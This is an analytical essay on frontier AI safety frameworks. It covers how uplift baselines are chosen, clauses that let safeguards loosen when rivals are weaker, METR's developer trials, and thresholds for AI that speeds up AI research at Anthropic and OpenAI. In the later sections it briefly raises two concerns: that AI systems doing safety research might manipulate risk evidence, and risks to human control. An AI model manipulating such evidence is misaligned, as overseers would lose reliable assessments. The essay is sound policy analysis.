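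A fixed baseline year also becomes less informative once every leading model has crossed the threshold relative to it. This is a reason to add a higher threshold, but not to remove the existing safeguards.

### The case for a current baseline

A current baseline, which gives the comparison group the tools already on the market, measures the effect of releasing the model. The developer controls that decision but not which other tools are available. If the model adds almost nothing to those tools, restricting it inconveniences legitimate users without preventing much harm. A current baseline is also easier to test because the control group can use today's internet.

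The strength of this case depends on which tools the baseline includes. Suppose a rival's model could raise beginners' success to 20%, but its safeguards reliably block that help. Beginners still succeed 15% of the time, so the baseline should be 15%. If the new model's developer counted the rival's model as available, it would calculate an uplift of zero and might release its own model without safeguards. The rival could use the same argument to drop its safeguards. Beginners' success would then rise from 15% to 20%, even though each developer had calculated an uplift of zero.

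For misuse, a current baseline should therefore include only the help that a malicious person could get. Open-weight models belong in it because their developers can't monitor or recall the copies that people run on their own machines. The uplift from a new closed model depends on how far the open-weight models lag behind it. If models improve by a factor of 1.2 with each release, as in the earlier example, a lag of n releases gives an uplift of 1.2ⁿ.

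| Lag of open-weight models | Uplift from the newest closed model | Threshold at a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 release | 1.2 times | Not crossed |
| 2 releases | 1.44 times | Not crossed |
| 3 releases | 1.73 times | Not crossed |
| 4 releases | 2.07 times | Crossed |

If open-weight models stay three releases behind closed models, no closed model ever crosses the threshold, however capable it becomes, whereas every new closed model crosses it if the lag stays at four. When an open-weight model catches up with a particular closed model, the closed model's uplift falls to zero.

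At that point the developer may be right to relax its safeguards, because they now prevent very little. They may still have been worth having, since they delayed wide access to the ability by the length of the lag and gave others time to prepare. So the lag seems more useful for deciding how long safeguards should last than for deciding whether a model needs them.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

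OpenAI's framework uses a fixed baseline and a changing one at different stages. To decide whether a model has reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. When OpenAI assesses whether the model's safeguards are good enough, its advisers also consider the risk from other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and any public evidence of how those developers safeguard them.

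The framework goes further in a clause on marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what is already there. If another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must then meet three conditions:

1. It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
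2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause doesn't change the threshold, so a model at High stays at High. This is better than moving the baseline, because outsiders can still see that the model has a dangerous ability and that the developer has chosen to protect it less.

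The third condition allows large reductions in safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could reduce its own to 30% and still meet the condition. The first condition has to prevent this, and it would if the rival's model were less useful to attackers than OpenAI's. But the word "meaningfully" allows risk to increase gradually, as with the ten releases. If several developers each make an adjustment that adds a little risk, each might satisfy the condition. The public acknowledgements would at least let someone add up the changes.

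Other developers had similar provisions in 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic promised that if it reconsidered its safeguards because of another developer, it would keep them more conservative than that developer's and push for regulation. Google could adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully different from widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". This test is doubtful for a recent model, because a lack of demonstrated harm after a few weeks is weak evidence of safety over the following years.

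### Recreating the world of 2021

To test a model against a fixed year, researchers need a control group that has only that year's tools. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies or were running them in the summer of 2025. The interviewees suggested giving participants locked-down laptops, blocking AI websites, and letting people who had secretly used AI admit it after the study without losing pay or facing another penalty.

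These measures control what people use during a study, but not what they learned before it. A beginner who spent last year asking a chatbot about her family letters will bring what she learned to the study. She may also find web pages that other people wrote with AI. If the control group scores 8% when real beginners in 2021 would have scored 5%, the measured uplift falls from 4 times to 2.5 times. The error can also go in the opposite direction. If the control group has forgotten how to search an archive without help and scores only 3%, the measured uplift rises to 6.7 times.

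A comparison group from before AI assistants would not be free of tools, either. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion long before AI assistants. The studies the researchers discussed used very different control conditions, from basic internet search to help from human experts.

The group with the model can also get better at using it. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that newcomers to AI may gain little from a model because they don't know how to use it, but could do much better after six months' practice. If 20% of beginners succeed with the model today, 25% might succeed with the same model next year. A developer's judgment that a model is below the threshold could therefore be correct at release but wrong a year later.

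Another interviewee said that people often confuse how well users do with a model now and how well they would do after several years of experience. For a model that will stay in use, a capability threshold should cover both. Researchers could train participants before the trial, or recruit people who already use AI well. OpenAI accepts the general point, since it treats any one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model.

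A cheaper way to fix a baseline is to reuse the results of an old control group. The laboratory trial in Massachusetts has an internet-only group from 2025, so researchers who repeated its tasks with a newer model could compare the new participants with that group. They would not have to recreate an earlier internet, but without random assignment, the new participants might differ from the old ones. One of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that even the same people would perform differently six months later because they would know more about AI.

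Paskov and colleagues distinguish a *control condition*, the comparison group within one study, from a *baseline*, the reference point for comparing uplift across studies or over time. This distinction suggests that researchers could also run each trial against the free tools of the day and multiply the results, much as statisticians link price indices from different years. For example, if one trial showed that free tools had tripled success since 2021, and the next showed that a new model multiplied it by a further 1.33, the total increase since 2021 would be fourfold.

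Errors in the separate trials multiply too. If ten linked trials each underestimate the ratio by 5%, the combined ratio will be about 40% too low. A few large trials that each cover several years would be more reliable and better at detecting an effect.

### Which experts must the model beat?

A fixed task avoids most of these problems. Suppose an archive has 100 letters with known texts, and a model meets the threshold by transcribing at least 62 of them without a mistake. A model that gets 65 right meets the threshold whether it is tested in 2021 or 2030.

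Whether a model meets an "expert level" threshold depends on the tools the experts have. Suppose archivists score 60 by themselves and 80 with AI. A model that scores 65 beats the unaided archivists but falls well short of those with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* criticizes many capability thresholds for referring to improving human abilities or automating expert-level work without specifying whether the human baseline has access to AI.

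If the comparison group is experts working as they normally do, they will now often be using AI. In May 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. Half regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When METR asked in three ways how much more value they produced because of AI, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. One version asked how many copies of themselves, with the same knowledge but no AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

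If these answers were accurate, an expert standard could be nearly twice as high if the experts had AI. METR doubts the answers are that accurate. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff, who knew about its earlier research on overestimation, reported the smallest gains. Still, the survey shows that many people in an expert tier no longer think of unaided work as their normal performance.

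The trouble with using AI-assisted experts as the standard is that each new model helps them too. Suppose three generations of models produce these scores on the letters:

| Generation | Archivists alone | Archivists with the newest model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 80 | 65 |
| 2 | 60 | 87 | 78 |
| 3 | 60 | 93 | 90 |

The third model makes far fewer mistakes than any unaided archivist, but still more than archivists who use it. It would match them only when they no longer improved on its work. Comparing a model with people who use it is therefore a poor way to decide when the model is dangerous, though it may tell us something useful about the future of archivists.

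A developer can avoid the problem by reusing the scores of unaided experts, as OpenAI does on the virology test. But the questions must stay out of the training data, or the model's score will rise without any improvement in ability.

If the developer instead measures a new group of experts every few years, the standard could fall as experts lose skill. If unaided archivists' scores fell from 60 to 50 because they seldom read the script without software, a model that scores 55 would go from below expert level to above it without improving.

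Loss of skill can also distort an uplift threshold. Suppose beginners become so used to AI that only 10% can now transcribe a letter with the other free tools, down from 15%, while 20% still succeed with the model. The uplift rises from 1.33 times to 2, enough to cross a threshold set at a doubling. The model now makes a bigger difference, but only because beginners do worse without it. A developer should therefore report both success rates rather than just the ratio.

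### Developers who don't want to work without AI

METR's trials with software developers show how quickly an unaided comparison group can become hard to recruit. In the first trial, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points on average.

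That result describes the tools of early 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones. METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Its 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in total.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
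| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks that AI probably does speed developers up more than it did in early 2025, but it calls the new data only very weak evidence of how much. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

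A trial understates how much AI helps if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves 1 hour on each of six tasks and 7 hours on each of the other four, which is 34 of the 100 hours, or 34%. If she submits only the first six, the trial finds a saving of 6 hours out of 60, or 10%. In a trial of a dangerous capability, the same bias could lead an AI company to clear a model that needed safeguards.

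Some developers also left tasks unfinished when METR assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran AI agents on one task while they worked on another, so they could hardly tell how long either had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. We therefore can't attribute the recruitment problems entirely to reluctance to work without AI, though METR's interviews and surveys suggest it was the main cause.

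The trials don't show that the developers had lost any skill. Someone can dislike working without AI and still be as good at it as before. Comparing times with and without AI couldn't establish whether skills had declined, because better tools and weaker unaided skills would both widen the gap. To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to test people on unaided tasks before they started using AI and on equally hard ones months later, ideally alongside a similar group that hadn't used AI in the meantime.

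METR is considering several changes to its design. Shorter trials with higher pay would make it easier to persuade people to work without AI. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part. Giving everybody the same fixed tasks would prevent participants from leaving out the tasks where AI helps most. It also suits capability thresholds well because a threshold has to specify a task anyway.

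Novices should remain easier to recruit than experts, because people who have never done a task aren't used to doing it with AI. Hiring experts to work without AI may become much more expensive. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, although METR considers this weak evidence. METR also expects that randomised trials might become more expensive as working without AI takes more extra effort. Developers that want to compare future models with unaided experts would therefore benefit from recording those experts' scores now, on private tests they can reuse.

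## Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

When a model speeds up AI research, it helps the staff of the company that built it, and that company also writes the threshold and judges whether the model has crossed it. There is also no control group, because researchers can withhold a model from half the beginners in a trial, but nobody can run a second Anthropic for a year without Claude. Even small comparisons have become difficult, as METR found when software developers in its trials didn't want to work without AI.

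The feared harm is also less direct than in biology or cybersecurity, since faster research isn't harmful in itself. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks, including risks to human control of the AI, could appear faster than its oversight can catch them. Anthropic expects that fast enough AI progress would make the other dangers in its policy arrive sooner. Both are concerned about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones.

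### Replacing the researchers or speeding them up

Anthropic's and OpenAI's top thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research can each be met in either of two ways, one based on relative uplift and the other on absolute performance. The 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's framework had a similar pair of conditions but listed them as separate levels.

| | Absolute performance | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|
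| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research |
| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | A new model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

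A model could meet either condition without the other. Suppose researchers spend 10% of their time choosing which experiments to run, and a model does everything else almost instantly. Research could run nearly ten times as fast, though the model can't replace the staff. Now suppose a model could replace every researcher, but the company's chips are already fully used for experiments. The model would meet the performance condition but might barely speed up progress.

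Anthropic's allowance for cost makes its performance condition easier to meet. If its researchers cost $1 billion a year, models that did all their work for $5 billion a year would still meet the condition. The allowance is sensible because a company might well pay extra for models that can work around the clock, and the price may fall. If the cost of running the models halved every year, it would fall to $1 billion in a little over two years.

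OpenAI's High level is an uplift threshold. A model reaches it if its impact, measured against OpenAI researchers' 2024 baseline, equals that of giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Like Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, it defines the size of the uplift by comparison with a human helper. The fixed baseline year matters because a researcher who already works with several AI agents might gain little from one more.

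The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the High level is low enough because models below it aren't frightening in this area. OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, but in September it wrote that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today", as reported in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

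### Is a fivefold speed-up too late?

OpenAI calls the research agent a leading indicator and the shorter model generation a lagging one. The agent could serve as a warning before progress speeds up, while a shorter generation can only confirm a speed-up that has already lasted for months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks, which is one-fifth of the 2024 time if the step originally took about 20 weeks.

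*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, objects that the lagging condition would let about three years of progress accumulate before it triggered. That figure fits if "several months" means seven, because seven months at five times the speed is 35 months of progress. If it means three, the total is 15. The post's complaint that OpenAI hasn't specified the number of months is therefore at least as important as its complaint about the factor of five. OpenAI also hasn't defined a "generational" improvement, so it could dispute whether a new model was a full generation ahead of the last.

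The leading indicator could trigger earlier, which weakens the objection that the threshold comes too late. But OpenAI doesn't explain what would make a research agent "superhuman", and according to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator. A company needs more outside checking when it applies two vague conditions to its own staff's work than when it runs a fixed cybersecurity test.

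The post suggests stopping when a model's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, reaches two months. METR defines this horizon as the working time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This threshold would replace both of OpenAI's conditions with a single absolute performance anchor. Outsiders could check it, but they would need many tasks that take people about two months, and a model could still speed up research greatly while failing most of them.

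### Doubling output without doubling progress

In its April 2026 clarification, Anthropic rejected the assumption that AI progress will double in speed if AI makes every researcher twice as productive.

Anthropic uses "double the rate" to mean two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, the company's computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each triple in a normal year, so its effective computing power grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 81, so a single year at double the rate must also multiply it by 81, rather than by 18.

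We can calculate the rate for other years with logarithms:

rate = ln(growth in computing power × gain from better algorithms) ÷ ln 9

Suppose AI doubles researchers' output, and algorithms therefore improve twice as fast. Writing code faster doesn't produce more chips, so computing power still grows threefold.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Computing power | Algorithms | Combined | Overall rate |
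|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | 1.0 |
| Twice as fast | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times | 1.5 |
| Three times as fast | 3 times | 27 times | 81 times | 2.0 |

Algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Even making them improve twice as fast may take much more than twice the research output, because researchers try the most promising ideas first and then wait for chips to test the rest. If doubling the output makes algorithms improve only 1.4 times as fast, the overall rate rises to 1.2 times its original level.

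When METR studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while METR estimated that benchmark progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figures aren't strictly comparable. The first describes the latest model and comes from informal polls and interviews. Such self-reports may be unreliable, since developers in METR's earlier trial greatly overestimated how much time AI saved them. The second covers about a year, including months when staff had weaker models. Still, a company that set its threshold at a doubling of productivity, as judged by its own researchers, would have crossed it long ago.

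### Three comparisons in five months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI research, one for the automation of entry-level work and one for a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling. The company could rule out that a model had reached either by showing that it couldn't yet do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours.

By April 2026, Anthropic's policy no longer had the entry-level threshold and had only one threshold for automated research, with the two conditions in the table above. Anthropic said it might be sensible to add thresholds that were earlier or easier to measure. It then had trouble deciding what baseline to use for a doubled rate.

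| Version | Comparison |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February | AI progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1, April | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July | That expected rate, and also the fastest sustained rate ever observed without significant help from AI |

The February version used a fixed historical baseline, which the April version replaced with a counterfactual one. The July version requires a doubling relative to both baselines. The historical rate must have lasted at least three model generations, so one unusually good year doesn't raise the threshold.

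Let r be the current rate of progress, c the rate expected now without AI, and h the fastest sustained rate in the past without AI. The comparisons are

April: r ≥ 2c

July: r ≥ 2c and r ≥ 2h

Suppose progress now runs at a rate of 1.0, would run at 0.4 without AI, and ran at 1.0 in an earlier period when AI contributed little. This meets the threshold as worded in April, because progress is more than twice as fast (2.5 times) as it would be without AI. The July wording also requires progress to be at least twice as fast as in the earlier period, so a rate of 1.0 falls short of the required 2.0.

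| Situation | r | c | h | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Doubled | Not doubled |
| AI doubles a steady rate | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Doubled | Doubled |
| Mostly more chips | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | Not doubled | Not doubled |

The last row shows why Anthropic kept the counterfactual comparison. A company that bought enough chips could double its historical rate of progress without much help from AI, and it would still meet a purely historical standard.

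A doubling crosses the threshold only if it plausibly comes largely from automated research and the trend seems "likely to lead" to even greater acceleration. In April, it was enough that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration. Anthropic also changed this wording in July, and both July changes make the threshold harder to cross.

### Anthropic's reason, and what it leaves out

Anthropic says people had raised the case in the first row of the table, where overall progress is steady or slowing but much faster than it would be without AI. There could then be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate, because research might be getting harder about as fast as AI was getting better at it. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it admits has been hard to define in practice.

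That is a good reason to distinguish the first row from the second. Recursive self-improvement should speed up progress, so a threshold that triggers when progress isn't speeding up doesn't identify it.

But in the first row, AI accounts for 60% of all progress. A company in that position has handed much of its research to AI, and probably some of its safety work too. In its recommendations for this threshold, Anthropic warns that AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. This danger depends on how much of the work AI does, so it would be just as serious if the company had progressed equally fast without AI five years earlier.

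A steady rate of progress can also change suddenly. Suppose a chip shortage has pushed the unaided rate down from 1.0 to 0.4, and then the shortage ends. If AI still multiplies progress by 2.5, the overall rate jumps from 1.0 to 2.5. The company would cross the July threshold with little time to prepare, although its dependence on AI would have been visible for years under the April wording.

Anthropic has two partial answers. Its policy has a separate threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets, which covers some of the danger from dependence. Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects, not only one that it observes, so it could act before the shortage ended if it saw the end coming. The July wording is therefore a better definition of recursive self-improvement than the April wording, but a worse trigger for the safeguards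 that a company needs simply because AI does most of its research.

Anthropic presented the April revision as mostly a clarification, but the revision dropped the historical comparison, which the July version partly restored. Anthropic thus changed its standard of comparison twice in five months as its models approached the threshold, which makes it hard for outsiders to know which results would have counted. The changes didn't let Anthropic avoid the threshold for long.

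### Leading a quarter of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Humans supervised this work, and EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reports that none of the company's research was fully autonomous.

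In September, Anthropic still hadn't found a sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. That month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| | Share of work that Claude leads | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Who directs the work | How fast models improve |
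| Closest anchor | Absolute performance | Relative uplift |
| Who judged it | Anthropic's own models | Anthropic, from benchmark scores and its own judgement |
| Result | 26% in August | No sustained doubling by September |

The two results are compatible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, since 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35. But the 26% leaves out work that a person leads with Claude's help. If Claude also doubled the speed of the remaining 74%, research would be 2.7 times as fast, and Claude would still lead 26% of the original tasks.

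The share can also overstate Claude's contribution. Some of the projects it leads may be extra experiments that nobody would have run before, and a hundred of those may add less than one good idea from a person. The share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but the rating comes from the same family of models that did the work. The rise suggests that Claude is taking over more kinds of work, but it gives little indication of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving.

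EconoTimes reports that Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks four conditions for models to build improved successors remain unmet. He may be right, but Anthropic's uplift condition describes an earlier stage, which people with very good AI assistants could reach.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on acceleration comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR combined results on many benchmarks using Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated that the rate had about doubled, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

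METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Most of AI's contribution came from people using models as assistants, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

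Whether this amounts to a doubling under Anthropic's policy depends on whether the current rate of progress is compared with the historical rate or with the rate expected today without AI. Suppose progress used to run at 1.0 with little help from AI and now runs at 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, the rate without AI would now be about 1.18. The current rate is then 1.9 times the historical rate but only 1.6 times the rate expected without AI. With METR's upper figure of 2.8, the second ratio is just over 2.

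The ratio also rises if AI was already helping before October 2025. If AI supplied a fifth of the earlier progress, the rate without AI today would be about 0.98, and the ratio would again be 1.9. METR's evidence therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic crossed the threshold, but it puts the company close enough that being below the threshold shouldn't have reassured it.

According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's official position was more cautious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because a threshold meant as an early warning is supposed to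 trigger while the risk is still low.

The estimate depends on which models are included. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in speed. An earlier estimate, in a card for a Haiku model, was about 1.7, and including the newest unreleased models raised it to 1.9. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. People without access to internal models would have struggled to show that he was wrong.

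METR gave several reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report that the acceleration may be limited to "well-specified tasks", which a computer can grade, and not extend to messier work. Anthropic's records may also understate its earlier progress. Diario Popular adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. This matters a great deal under the July wording, which compares the current rate with the *fastest* sustained rate of the past. If an earlier run of three generations had reached 1.3 on the same scale, the current rate of 1.9 would be less than 1.5 times as fast.

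Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This dilemma is specific to this domain. A developer can publish how much a model helps novices with a harmless laboratory task, but the most convincing evidence of faster AI research also shows others how to achieve it.

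### A threshold crossed in advance

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

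Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. The policy allows for this by counting a doubling that Anthropic expects. This is odd for a capability threshold, because developers otherwise decide whether a particular model has reached a certain level of ability. Several models and hundreds of people contribute to the company's uplift over many months, so no single model needs to have crossed the threshold.

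Anthropic was right to act on its expectations. A company that waited to observe a sustained doubling would have to let it continue for months before it could be sure, and critics fault OpenAI's lagging condition for the same delay. But expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than benchmark scores, and Anthropic could equally have said that it didn't expect a doubling to last.

To meet the threshold's requirements, Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all its critical AI development work, run large research projects on security, test its models systematically for dangerous goals, and publish the results with outside review. It recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry, under which developers should be able to argue strongly that nobody, including the best-resourced states and the company's own chief executive, could use their models to cause a catastrophe.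 Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting that standard if other developers don't.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, it promises to delay development until it can make such an argument. That evidence would be hard to find, because OpenAI already has a model at High and hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. Otherwise, its policy allows it to cross this threshold and continue development.
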